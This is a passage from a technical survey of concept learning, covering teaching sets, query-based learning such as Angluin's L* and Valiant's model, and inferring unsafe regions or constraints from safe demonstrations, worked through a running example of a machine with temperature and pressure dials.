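In *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, Young, Plotkin and Linz removed much of the dependence on the order of examples. Their program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each feature of a concept, much like the specific and general boundaries of a version space. It moves the lower bound only in response to positive examples and the upper bound only in response to negative ones. They proved that the program reaches the same result from the same examples in any order. If all the positive examples come first, it never has to retract a conclusion.

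The machine shows why the positive examples should come first. Suppose the learner sees a safe run at (9,8) and then an unsafe run at (12,13). Both dials have changed, so the learner might wrongly conclude that temperature 12 is too high, and it would have to revise this after a later safe run at (14,10). If the learner sees the run at (14,10) before the unsafe one, it already knows that temperature 12 is safe at some pressures, and it can correctly attribute the unsafe result to pressure 13. So whether a negative example is a near miss depends on what the learner already knows.

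Better bookkeeping does not help if the program assumes the wrong form for the concept. Winston's arch is a list of conditions that must all hold. Bundy and colleagues point out that most of the learning programs they compared could not handle concepts of the form "either this or that". If the safe settings may form two rectangles, an unsafe run at (16,8) no longer shows that the settings beyond it are unsafe, because a second safe rectangle might begin at temperature 17.

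### The teaching dimension

In 1995, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns gave a precise measure of how many examples a teacher needs. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano had proposed essentially the same idea in 1991. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labeled examples consistent with that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest-to-teach concept. The learner needs no special method, because a teaching set leaves only one concept in the version space.

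Six examples are enough to teach the machine's safe rectangle:

- safe runs at the opposite corners (6,4) and (15,11)
- unsafe runs at (5,8) and (16,8), just beyond the temperature limits
- unsafe runs at (10,3) and (10,12), just beyond the pressure limits

The corners show that the target contains at least the 80 safe settings, and each unsafe run prevents the rectangle from growing on one side. No smaller set would work. For each side, some rectangle extends the target by one row or column, and only an unsafe run in that row or column excludes it. At least two safe runs are needed because a single one cannot touch all four sides.

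Rectangles at the edge of the dials need fewer unsafe runs, and no rectangle needs more than six examples, so the teaching dimension is 6. With k dials and enough room on each, it is 2 + 2k. For ten dials, a teacher therefore needs 22 examples for the learner to get the rectangle exactly right, compared with the 1,199 random safe runs in the earlier calculation.

When at most one of 400 settings is forbidden, 400 of the 401 possible concepts can each be taught with a single example. If a setting is forbidden, one unsafe run identifies it, which no number of safe runs can do. If nothing is forbidden, the teacher has to show all 400 settings, because any setting left out might be forbidden. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 400. With infinitely many settings, "everything is allowed" has no finite teaching set.

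A good teacher is much more useful than a random sample when a rare setting destroys the machine. Thousands of random runs may miss that setting, but a teacher who knows about it can show it to the learner.

The number of negatives a teacher needs depends heavily on the class of concepts. If the safe settings may form up to two rectangles, a teacher who wants to teach the usual single rectangle must show all 320 unsafe settings, because any setting left out could be a second, very small rectangle. A few near misses were enough to teach the arch, but they are not enough for every concept.

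### What the teacher may assume about the learner

The negative examples in a teaching set often only rule out concepts that are too large. If the teacher knows the learner always guesses the smallest concept that fits, the teacher can omit these examples. In the machine example, the two corners are then enough. For the class of up to two rectangles, the teacher can show the 80 safe settings and leave out the 320 unsafe ones.

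This convention does not help in every class. A learner that guesses the smallest concept still has to see all 400 settings before it guesses that everything is allowed. The opposite convention, guessing the largest concept that fits, works much better there.

| Target | No convention | Learner guesses the smallest concept | Learner guesses the largest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle of 80 safe settings | 2 safe, 4 unsafe | 2 safe | 1 safe, 4 unsafe |
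| All 400 settings except one | 1 unsafe | 1 unsafe | 1 unsafe |
| All 400 settings | 400 safe | 400 safe | none |

Sandra Zilles and colleagues developed a general way to build such conventions, called recursive teaching. The teacher and learner first set aside the concepts with the smallest teaching sets. They then find teaching sets for the remaining concepts, ignoring the ones set aside, and repeat the process until none are left. If several concepts fit the teacher's examples, the learner chooses the one set aside last.

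For rectangles, this leads the learner to guess the smallest one that fits the examples. The rectangle of all 400 settings is removed first, since no other rectangle contains both (1,1) and (20,20), and smaller ones follow once the larger ones that contain them have been removed. For the class with at most one forbidden setting, the learner guesses the largest concept that fits. The 400 concepts with a forbidden setting are removed first, each taught by one unsafe run, which leaves only "everything is allowed", and that needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension of this class is therefore 1, while its ordinary teaching dimension is 400.

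A teacher's mistake has different effects under the two conventions. A teacher who forgets a corner of the rectangle leaves the learner too cautious, but one who doesn't know about the forbidden setting, or forgets to show it, leaves the learner believing that every setting is allowed. The learner can't distinguish this teacher from one who knows that every setting is safe. A designer should hesitate to use the convention that needs fewer examples unless the teacher's knowledge is reliable.

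### When a convention becomes a code

Suppose exactly one of the 400 settings is forbidden. The teacher and learner agree that the teacher will show the safe setting just above it, or setting 1 if the forbidden setting is 400. From a single safe run at 51, the learner can infer that 50 is forbidden. This inference depends on the agreement, because a safe run at 51 is not in itself evidence about 50. If an operator adds another safe run, at 120, the learner can't tell whether the forbidden setting is 50 or 119.

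Goldman and David Mathias proposed a test in 1996 to exclude such codes. The learner must still reach the right concept if someone adds more correctly labeled examples to the teacher's set. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, impose a similar requirement for the same reason. The smallest-rectangle convention passes the test because extra safe runs fall inside the target and do not change the guess. Recursive teaching also passes the test.

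Non-clashing teaching allows as much agreement as this test permits. Two concepts clash if each fits the other's teaching set. The code above has many clashes. For example, the teaching set for "50 is forbidden" is a safe run at 51, which also fits "119 is forbidden", and the teaching set for "119 is forbidden" is a safe run at 120, which also fits "50 is forbidden".

If no two concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose whole teaching set is among them. The target meets both conditions once the teacher has shown its set. No other concept can also meet them, because both teaching sets would then be among the examples and fit both concepts, which would be a clash. David Kirkpatrick, Hans Simon and Zilles proved in 2019 that no teaching method that passes Goldman and Mathias's test can have a smaller worst case than the best non-clashing method.

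### Teaching with positive examples alone

If the teacher may show only positive examples, the teaching set T_L for a concept L must lie inside L. Two concepts L and L′ clash if T_L lies inside L′ and T_L′ lies inside L. Mansouri and colleagues state that a countable class has finite, non-clashing positive teaching sets exactly when it is identifiable from text, and so exactly when every concept has a tell-tale set.

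One direction is that every non-clashing set T_L is a tell-tale. If T_L were not, some concept L′ in the class would contain T_L and be a proper subset of L. T_L′ lies inside L′ and therefore inside L, so L and L′ would clash.

To prove the converse, we list the concepts as L1, L2, L3 and so on, and start with a tell-tale for each. For every earlier concept that does not contain Lk, we add to Lk's set one item of Lk that the earlier concept lacks. Each set remains finite. Lk cannot clash with an earlier concept that lacks one of these added items. Every other earlier concept contains Lk and is larger, so its tell-tale does not fit inside Lk and the two cannot clash either.

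In the class of rules that each forbid exactly one of infinitely many settings, this construction gives the rule "all except 50" the teaching set 1 to 49. A learner that always guesses that the smallest unseen setting is forbidden needs exactly those examples.

Non-clashing sets may have to be much larger than tell-tales because a learner who has seen one for the target must be right immediately and stay right, while a guess based on a tell-tale may still need correcting. Suppose exactly one of 400 settings is forbidden. Any single safe setting is then a tell-tale. But for every two settings s and t, the non-clashing set for "all except s" must contain t, or the one for "all except t" must contain s. There are 79,800 such pairs and only 400 teaching sets, so at least one set must contain 200 or more settings, whereas one unsafe run would identify the forbidden setting.

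If "everything is allowed" is also possible, its tell-tale must contain all 400 settings. Mansouri and colleagues construct a similar class of languages from strings of 0s and 1s. One language contains every string, and each of the others lacks a single string shorter than a fixed length. When that length is ten, the class has 1,024 languages. Each can be recognized by an automaton with at most 11 states, but a tell-tale for the language of all strings needs 1,023 examples. A teacher may therefore still need many positive examples even when every concept has a small description.

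### Teaching a learner to generate

A teacher in that class needs no examples at all if the learner only has to produce valid strings, since every string of ten or more symbols belongs to all the languages. Mansouri and colleagues compare three goals for such a learner:

- Its outputs are correct from some point on.
- They are correct, and the set from which it draws them stops changing.
- It can also certify that this set is valid, because the set belongs to every concept that fits the examples.

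For any finite collection of infinite languages, one well-chosen example is enough for certification. The teacher groups the target's strings by which languages in the collection contain them. There are finitely many groups, so at least one is infinite, and the teacher shows a string from it. Every language in the collection that contains this string contains the whole group, so the learner can keep drawing strings from that group forever. If an adversary chooses the examples instead, some collections of eight regular languages need more than 2^256 of them.

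A learner can also certify its outputs in some infinite classes where no fixed number of arbitrary examples is enough. In one such class, the i-th language consists of the even numbers from 2 to 2i and all numbers of the form 2^i × m − 1, where m is odd. The second language is 2, 4, 3, 11, 19, 27 and so on. An adversary can start with a long run of even numbers, which many of the languages share. But each odd number belongs to only one language, so if the teacher shows 3, the learner knows the target is the second language.

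When at most one of infinitely many settings is forbidden, the three goals require very different examples. Suppose the learner proposes only settings above the highest it has seen. If setting 50 is forbidden, one safe run at 51 makes all its later proposals correct. No finite set of safe runs can make the learner settle on a fixed set of proposals in every case. If some runs made it settle when everything is allowed, it would propose the same set after those runs even if one of the settings in that set were forbidden. Safe runs also cannot certify any setting that has not yet appeared. One unsafe run at the forbidden setting certifies all the others, but someone has to know which setting to try, or the learner has to find it by asking.

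## Queries and counterexamples as substitutes for given negatives

A learner without a teacher to pick informative negative examples can look for them by asking questions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares several kinds of question, including these two:

- In a membership query, the learner names one item and finds out whether it belongs to the target.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole concept and finds out whether it is the target. If it isn't, the learner gets a counterexample, which is an item that belongs to either the proposal or the target but not to both.

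An equivalence query combines two questions that a learner could also ask separately: whether the proposal contains everything in the target (a superset query) and whether everything in the proposal belongs to the target (a subset query). A text eventually presents any target item that the proposal lacks, so it can partly replace superset queries, but it can't replace subset queries because their counterexamples are always negative.

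Superset queries alone are enough to identify some classes, such as the pattern languages, which Angluin had shown to be identifiable from text. With the symbols 0 and 1, a learner needs at most 251 superset queries to identify any pattern of 20 symbols. It finds the length first, then the fixed symbols, and then which variables repeat. A learner limited to membership, equivalence and subset queries can need more than a million, because a pattern without variables produces only one string, and each query may rule out only one such pattern.

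A learner that can ask unlimited membership queries can query every item in turn and so produce its own version of Gold's informant. It can then identify every countable class in the limit. Most of the theory of queries therefore concerns how few queries a learner needs.

### One question or four hundred

In the class where at most one of 400 settings is forbidden, a learner that uses only membership queries may have to ask about all 400. A learner that uses equivalence queries needs only one, because it can propose that every setting is allowed, and if that is wrong, the only possible counterexample is the forbidden setting.

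This advantage can disappear if the learner may propose only concepts from the class. Suppose exactly one setting is forbidden, so "everything is allowed" is not in the class. If the learner proposes "all except 7" when the target is "all except 50", both 7 and 50 are counterexamples. An unhelpful teacher returns 7, which shows only that 7 is allowed, so the learner may need 399 proposals.

Angluin describes how a learner that may propose any set can avoid this. The learner proposes the majority vote, which is the set of items that more than half of the remaining concepts contain. Any counterexample rules out at least half of those concepts, so a learner that starts with N concepts needs at most log₂ N proposals, rounded down. In the class with exactly one forbidden setting, the majority vote is "everything is allowed", so the first counterexample identifies the forbidden setting. After the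 machine's first three safe runs, 2,695 rectangles remain, and 11 proposals are enough to identify the right one.

### Learning an automaton with L*

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns any regular language from membership and equivalence queries. No learner can identify the class of regular languages from text. A regular language is the set of sequences that a finite automaton accepts. The automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state in which it ends.

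Suppose a machine takes two commands, h for heat and c for cool, and a sequence of commands is unsafe if it contains hh. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each ending. It uses membership queries to check whether each beginning followed by each ending is safe. Beginnings with identical rows may lead to the same state.

1. L* starts with the empty sequence as its only ending and finds that the empty sequence, h and c are all safe. Their rows are identical, so it proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
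2. The teacher returns the counterexample hh. L* adds h and hh to its main list of beginnings and asks about the sequences that are one command longer.
3. The empty sequence and h still have identical rows, but adding h to each gives a safe sequence in one case and an unsafe one in the other. They must lead to different states, so L* adds h as a second ending to separate them.
4. The table now has three different rows. L* proposes an automaton with three states, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

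| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| empty sequence | safe | safe |
| h | safe | unsafe |
| hh | unsafe | unsafe |
| c | safe | safe |
| hc | safe | safe |
| hhh | unsafe | unsafe |
| hhc | unsafe | unsafe |

The top three rows give the three states. In the first, the machine may heat. In the second, it has just heated and must cool next. In the third, it has already broken the rule. The other rows show where each further command leads. For example, hc has the same row as the empty sequence, so cooling after heating returns the machine to its first state.

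The table required information about 11 different sequences, and L* made two equivalence queries. Its first proposal allowed every sequence, and a single counterexample showed that it was wrong.

In general, suppose the smallest automaton for the target has n states, the alphabet has k symbols, and the longest counterexample has m symbols. Each new proposal has more states than the one before and never more than n, so L* makes at most n equivalence queries. The table has at most n endings and n + m(n − 1) beginnings on the main list, and each of those beginnings has k one-symbol extensions. The number of membership queries is therefore at most

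(k + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1)),

which is 63 for the heating example. A later refinement searches each counterexample by repeated halving and needs at most about (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m.

### Why L* needs both kinds of query

Membership queries alone are not enough to learn automata efficiently. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, refers to an argument based on passwords. An automaton that accepts only one string of 20 zeros and ones needs 22 states, but a membership query about any other string rules out only that string. A learner may therefore need more than a million queries to find the accepted string, even if it knows how many states the automaton has.

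The same paper shows that equivalence queries alone are not enough either. For any reasonably small automaton the learner proposes, there is a string that the automaton classifies differently from nearly all of a large set of possible targets. An adversary returns this string as the counterexample, which rules out only the few targets that classify it as the proposed automaton does. The number of queries the learner needs therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the target automaton.

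This result depends on the adversary's freedom to choose counterexamples. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* shows that equivalence queries are enough for efficient learning if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in lexicographic (dictionary-like) order.

Few people could check a whole automaton and say whether it is exactly right. Angluin suggests replacing each equivalence query with a test on random labeled examples. If one of them contradicts the proposal, it serves as the counterexample. To end with an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can accept its i-th proposal if it survives

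(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

examples. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this means 37 examples for the first proposal and 44 for the second. The learner then has only the guarantee of approximate learning.

### Valiant's learner

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) combined random positive examples with membership queries. Hanneke and colleagues point out that its main model differs from PAC learning, although the paper usually gets the credit for PAC learning. Valiant's learner sees no random negative examples, and its guess must never include an item outside the target, though it may leave out a small share of the positive examples.

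Valiant gave the learner examples because a learner with only queries could be left to guess. If only one combination of features belongs to the target, the learner could have to ask about combinations one by one until it finds the right one.

One of his algorithms learns rules of the form "safe if all of these safeguards are on, or all of those". Suppose a machine has a guard, a fan, a brake, an alarm and a lamp, and is safe exactly when the guard and fan are both on or the brake is on. The learner sees a safe run with the guard, fan and lamp on. It asks, for each of the three, whether the machine would still be safe without it. The answer is no for the guard and the fan, and yes for the lamp. The learner concludes that the guard and fan together are enough.

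It then waits for a safe run that this rule does not cover, such as one with only the brake and alarm on. Two more queries show that the brake matters and the alarm doesn't, which completes the rule.

The learner never allows anything unsafe, because it drops a safeguard only after finding out that the machine is safe without it. For a rule with d alternatives and t features, it needs at most dt queries, or ten in this case. By Valiant's bound, 86 safe examples are enough to give the learner at least a 0.9 probability of missing no more than a tenth of safe runs.

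Three of the five answers in this example were "unsafe", one for each safeguard the finished rule requires. Each unsafe run was a near miss like the ones Winston's teacher had to supply, but the learner produced it by changing one feature of a safe run.

Valiant also found a class that can be learned without queries. In this class, a safe item must satisfy every rule on a list, and each rule requires at least one of up to k conditions to hold. The learner starts with all such rules and deletes any that a safe example breaks.

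### Certifying a sample with a few queries

Hanneke and colleagues determined which classes are learnable in Valiant's model when the domain is finite. With d yes-or-no features there are 2^d items, and a learner could ask about them all, so the definition limits the numbers of examples and queries to a polynomial in d. They dropped Valiant's further requirements that the learner run quickly and that its guess belong to the class.

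They prove that a class is learnable exactly when every set S of positive examples that fits some concept has a certificate of length polynomial in d. A certificate is a series of queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every concept consistent with all the answers contains all of S.

For rectangles, four queries can certify a sample of any size. The learner asks about the runs with the lowest and highest temperatures and the lowest and highest pressures, since any rectangle that contains these runs contains the rest. The learner already knows the answers, which is consistent with its being able to learn rectangles without queries.

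Certificates are enough for learning because the learner can output the closure, which is the set of items that belong to every concept consistent with the answers. The closure never includes anything outside the target. A short series of queries can lead to only a limited number of different guesses, so a guess that contains every example in a large random sample is unlikely to miss much of the target. To prove the converse, Hanneke and colleagues run a successful learner on random draws from S and turn the draws into queries. The answers certify a fixed share of S, and repeating the process on the remainder certifies the rest.

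### Halfspaces

No fixed number of positive examples is enough to learn halfspaces in the plane (the regions on one side of a straight line), because the convex hull of the examples can have any number of corners, and each corner may provide separate information. A learner with membership queries can replace the hull with a triangle.

The learner picks a corner of the hull and extends the two edges that meet there to form a wedge containing all the examples. A third line closes the wedge into a triangle. The learner then asks about the triangle's corners. If all three are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because a halfspace that contains the corners contains everything between them. Otherwise, the learner tries another corner of the hull.

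At least one corner must work. If the true boundary is moved toward the hull without turning, the wedge at the first corner it touches lies entirely on the safe side, so the learner can close that wedge into a safe triangle. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so one that contains a large enough sample also contains most future safe runs. With m examples, the learner needs at most 3m queries.

Hanneke and colleagues extend this method to any number of dimensions. The numbers of examples and queries grow polynomially, but the computation may take much longer. The learner must be able to ask about any point in the space. If every feature is 0 or 1 and the learner can ask only about such points, halfspaces are no longer learnable, because for each such point, some halfspace excludes it and includes all the others.

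### One forbidden setting among infinitely many

A learner faces the same difficulty in the class where at most one of infinitely many settings is forbidden. If every setting is allowed, each query shows only that one more setting is safe. To certify a sample of 1,000 different safe settings, the learner must ask about each one, so the certificates have no maximum length.

Suppose an adversary forbids one of 1,000 settings at random, and operators use the other 999 equally often. The learner gets 50 safe examples and may ask 50 queries. It has at most a 50/950 chance, or about 5 percent, of finding the forbidden setting with its queries. If it doesn't find it, at least 900 settings remain untested. To cover 90 percent of safe runs, the learner has to allow at least 800 of these, and the forbidden setting is probably among them. The learner therefore fails more than four times in five. If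 the learner gets more examples and queries, the adversary can start with more settings.

Unlike a PAC learner with labeled runs, Valiant's learner must never allow the forbidden setting, even if operators rarely use it. His model suits cases where even one unsafe action is unacceptable, but some classes that are easy to learn approximately cannot be learned under it.

A similar limit applies to generation. Mansouri and colleagues show that with membership queries, requiring a learner to settle on a fixed set of outputs is no longer a restriction, but requiring it to certify that set still is. In the class with at most one forbidden setting, the learner can start by proposing that everything is allowed, ask about settings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and change its proposal only if it finds the forbidden one. It always settles on a correct set. But if everything is allowed, it can never certify an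 infinite set, because at any point some setting in the set is still untested.

### Asking a person or trying the action

The theory counts every query equally, whatever the answer. That is reasonable if the learner asks a person who can tell which settings are safe, but not if a robot has to try each setting to find out, because then every negative answer is an accident.

After the machine's three safe runs, the learner can search for each of the four limits separately. It tests temperatures at pressure 8 and pressures at temperature 10, since it knows both values are safe. It can halve the remaining range each time by asking about the middle, or it can start just beyond the closure and move outward one setting at a time until it gets an unsafe answer or reaches the end of the dial.

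| Limit | Possible values | Halving | Stepping outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 1–7 | 4 unsafe, 6 safe, 5 unsafe | 6 safe, 5 unsafe |
| Highest temperature | 14–20 | 17 unsafe, 15 safe, 16 unsafe | 15 safe, 16 unsafe |
| Lowest pressure | 1–5 | 3 unsafe, 4 safe | 4 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Highest pressure | 10–20 | 15 unsafe, 12 unsafe, 11 safe | 11 safe, 12 unsafe |

Halving needs at most 13 queries for any target rectangle. Here it takes 11, and 7 of them are unsafe. Stepping outward takes only 8 queries here because the true limits happen to be close to the closure, and 4 of them are unsafe. It can take up to 26, but it never causes more than one accident per limit. Any method that identifies this rectangle from individual settings must cause at least four accidents, because every teaching set for the rectangle includes at least four unsafe runs.

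The trade-off is greater on a finer dial. If 1,000 untried steps lie beyond the highest setting known to be safe, halving finds the limit in at most 10 queries, but up to 9 of them may cause accidents. Moving up one step at a time causes at most one accident but may take 1,000 queries. If the designer can accept two accidents, 45 queries are enough. The learner jumps ahead 45 steps, then 44, then 43 and so on until the first accident, and then moves one step at a time from the last safe setting.

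L* also causes accidents if it has to try each sequence. In the heating example, five of the 11 sequences are unsafe. When the halfspace learner chooses the wrong corner of the hull, at least one corner of its triangle is unsafe.

A person who can judge a whole rectangle could spare the robot these accidents. Suppose the robot always proposes the smallest rectangle that fits. Its proposals lie inside the target, so every counterexample is a safe setting, and the robot reaches the true limits after at most four counterexamples. A fifth query confirms that the rectangle is complete, which safe runs alone could never establish.

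The difficulty with queries is finding a source that can answer them. Valiant suggests that a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system could answer membership queries. A learner can use records of past accidents without causing new ones, but the records cover only settings that someone has already tried. Experts may also struggle to answer the questions a learner generates. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumors, where a system might have to produce a realistic image with exactly the features in question. She suggests that questions in more general terms, such as subset queries, may be more practical in such cases.

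If at most one of the machine's 400 settings is forbidden and nobody knows which, trying the settings in a different order does not remove the risk. The robot can find the forbidden setting only by using it, unless it already knows that one setting is forbidden and that the other 399 are safe.

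## Do safe demonstrations reveal what is forbidden?

A robot that cannot safely try the settings itself may have recordings of people who knew the limits. If those people stopped short of getting more of something they wanted, they may have been respecting a limit. How much the robot can infer from this depends on what it knows about their goals.

Suppose a machine's output rises with temperature plus pressure, and an operator who wants as much output as possible makes one safe run at (15,11). If the learner treats this run only as a positive example, 9,900 rectangles remain in the version space. But (16,11) and (15,12) would both have produced more. If the operator knew the limits and chose the best safe setting, both must be unsafe. The upper limits are then 15 and 11, which leaves 165 rectangles that differ only in their lower limits. If a second operator wants temperature and pressure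 as low as possible and chooses (6,4), one rectangle is left. The same two runs leave 1,440 rectangles if the learner doesn't know why the operators chose them.

### Negative examples from cheaper alternatives

In 2018, Chou and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for robots. The algorithm is given how the robot can move, where each task starts and ends, and what quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimize, such as path length. If a demonstration has the lowest value of that quantity among all safe ways to do the task, any trajectory that does the task with a lower value must break some unknown constraint.

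The algorithm uses random search to collect trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations. It starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is physically possible and its objective value is still lower, and repeats. It then looks for unsafe regions that contain no state from the demonstrations and at least one state from each collected trajectory.

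A whole unsafe trajectory is weak evidence. On a grid, one that passes through seven different cells, with safe cells at both ends, rules out at most one in 32 of the possible sets of unsafe cells. The algorithm therefore also changes short stretches of a demonstration while keeping the rest. If changing a single cell makes the trajectory score better on the task's objective, that cell must be unsafe, which rules out up to half of the sets. This gives the algorithm a near miss without anyone having to carry out the unsafe trajectory.

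Chou and colleagues tested how useful these computed negatives are on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. The table shows how many unsafe sets still fit the evidence.

| Demonstrations | Safe trajectories only | With computed unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited, and any combination of those could be unsafe, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. Adding the computed trajectories leaves only three sets, because six of the eight cells must be unsafe and so must at least one of the other two. No further task would separate these three sets, because every more efficient trajectory passes through both of the uncertain cells or neither.

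A computed negative can show that an unvisited cell is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The guess that every unvisited cell is unsafe always fits, because every trajectory that scores better than the demonstration contains at least one such cell. Computed negatives therefore only rule out guesses that count too many cells as safe, and the closure does not grow without further assumptions about the shape of the region.

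Safe demonstrations also reveal only the edge of the unsafe region. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, the learner can be certain only about unsafe states within Δx of the boundary. A trajectory that went deeper would have to pass through other unsafe states, and the learner could not tell which one made it unsafe. A complete shell of this thickness would be enough to keep the robot out, because the robot could not step over it. In practice, the learner often finds only parts of the shell. A straight-line demonstration provides no negatives, because there is no shorter path to compare it with.

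### Constraints of a known form

A grid becomes impractical when a robot has many joints, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) instead describe the unsafe region by a few unknown parameters, such as the limits of a box. They applied this method to a robot arm with seven joints, a quadrotor and a robot that pushes objects.

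To classify a state, the learner first assumes the state is unsafe and searches for parameters that fit all the evidence. If none exist, the state is guaranteed to be safe. The learner then makes the opposite assumption to check whether the state is guaranteed to be unsafe. If both searches succeed, the state remains uncertain. For the machine, the run at (15,11) guarantees that 1 setting is safe and 235 are unsafe, and leaves 164 uncertain. Adding the run at (6,4) leaves none of the 400 settings uncertain.

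The guarantees depend on the forbidden region having the assumed form. Suppose two box-shaped obstacles lie on either side of a long demonstrated path, but the learner assumes there is only one. Once the learner has used more efficient trajectories to detect the obstacle on the left, it will certify the right side as safe, because a single box covering both sides would cross the demonstrated path. If the number of boxes is unknown, the learner can add boxes until they fit the evidence, but this gives only a lower limit on the number. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations cannot provide an upper limit, since part of the constraint may never have affected what any demonstrator did. If a designer can supply a generous upper limit, the guarantees hold again, but they may cover very little.

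### Likelihood and the size principle

People rarely find the best trajectory exactly. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume only that better trajectories are more likely. If a set of constraints C allows all N demonstrations, their probability is

e^(R1 + R2 + ... + RN) / Z(C)^N,

where R1 to RN are the rewards of the demonstrations and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every trajectory that C allows. If C forbids any of the demonstrations, the probability is zero.

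The rewards in the numerator don't depend on C, so the learner should prefer the constraints with the smallest Z(C). If all trajectories have the same reward, Z(C) is proportional to the number of allowed trajectories, and the formula becomes the size principle. When rewards differ, the formula is a weighted version of the size principle, in which a trajectory counts for more if demonstrators would be more tempted to use it.

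Under this weighting, the absence of trajectories is more informative in some places than in others. If trajectories through a doorway would make up a share p of all runs when nothing is forbidden, forbidding the doorway multiplies the probability of N runs that all avoid it by (1/(1 − p))^N. When p is 20 percent, 30 such runs are about 808 times as probable if the doorway is forbidden as if it is allowed. When p is 0.1 percent, even 1,000 such runs are only 2.7 times as probable.

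The formula also has an implicit parameter for how carefully demonstrators pursue the reward, and the two kinds of inference correspond to its extremes. If demonstrators ignore the reward, all allowed trajectories are equally likely, as in strong sampling. If they pursue it perfectly, any trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must be forbidden, which is the rule that Chou and colleagues use.

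Like the size principle, the formula favors forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated unless something limits the possible constraints. Scobee and Sastry limit them by adding one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that explains the most, and stopping when the improvement becomes small. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related approach that weighs likelihood against the size of the constraint set. In both cases, the designer must decide how much evidence justifies adding another constraint.

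In a simulated grid of 81 cells, the method recovered most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and demonstrators would rarely have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, many of the constraints it added were false.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first estimated what the walkers wanted from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method then detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three free cells.

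### Demonstrators with unknown goals

Lindner and colleagues reject the assumption that the learner knows the reward. Drivers, for example, have different, unrecorded destinations and tastes, but all obey the same rules. The learner therefore treats each demonstration only as evidence that a policy is safe, and allows only policies in the convex hull of the demonstrations.

No larger set can be guaranteed safe even if every demonstrator behaved optimally, so assuming optimality doesn't help a learner work out what is forbidden unless it also knows something about the rewards. This is consistent with Chou and colleagues, whose computed negatives all depend on a known cost function. The disagreement is over whether designers can know that function.

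Lindner and colleagues show that learning a single reward that includes a penalty for unsafe behavior can fail. Suppose a delivery robot gets more reward for driving fast, but a safety rule allows it to drive fast at most half the time. The best policy within the rule is to drive fast exactly half the time. A learned reward can make this mixture optimal only if it gives fast and slow driving equal value, but then driving fast all the time, which breaks the rule, is also optimal.

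The hull approach can eventually reach full performance if demonstrators are optimal and their goals are varied enough. With linear rewards, some corner of the safe set is always a best policy, so the learner needs to see the corners that are best for its later tasks. Lindner and colleagues assume that those tasks come from the same distribution of goals as the demonstrations, and they bound how many demonstrations are enough. For a safe set with four corners, their formula gives 349 demonstrations for a 95 percent chance of losing no reward on a new task. For a ten-dimensional box, which has 1,024 corners, it gives about 203,000.

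They prove a similar result for demonstrators who only tend to choose better policies. With two features, four corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a moderate rationality setting of 1, the bound requires about 2.1 billion demonstrations. The proof shows that the learner eventually succeeds, but the bound is too loose to guide practice. Safety doesn't depend on either bound if the learner knows the demonstrated policies' average features exactly. If it has to estimate them from recorded runs, the guarantee allows a small violation with small probability.

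### How a wrong assumption about the demonstrator causes harm

If an operator uses (14,10) out of habit although (15,11) is safe, a learner that assumes the operator maximizes output will set the upper limits at 14 and 10 and forbid 17 safe settings. The learner makes the same mistake if the operator is saving power or following a manager's instructions.

Wrongly inferring that a setting is unsafe can also make the learner allow unsafe settings. In the class of up to two rectangles, after the safe runs at (7,5), (9,8) and (14,10), an unsafe run at (7,6) raised the number of settings known to be safe from 3 to 19. Suppose the learner does not observe that unsafe run but infers that (7,6) is unsafe, because it believes the first operator wanted as much pressure as possible at temperature 7. If the operator had no such aim and the safe settings are the block from (7,5) to (9,8) together with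 (14,10), 16 of those 19 settings are unsafe.

When demonstrators are imperfect, the learner usually requires a larger cost advantage before calling a trajectory unsafe. If a demonstration may cost up to 10 percent more than the best safe trajectory, the learner can infer that an alternative is unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1. Chou and colleagues point out that little evidence may remain if demonstrators could be far from optimal. When they recorded people steering a simulated car around an obstacle, they treated trajectories costing less than 90 percent of the demonstration as certainly unsafe. For those between 90 and 100 percent, they assigned a probability of being unsafe that decreased as cost rose. The reconstruction error was the largest in any of their experiments.

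### What more data cannot identify

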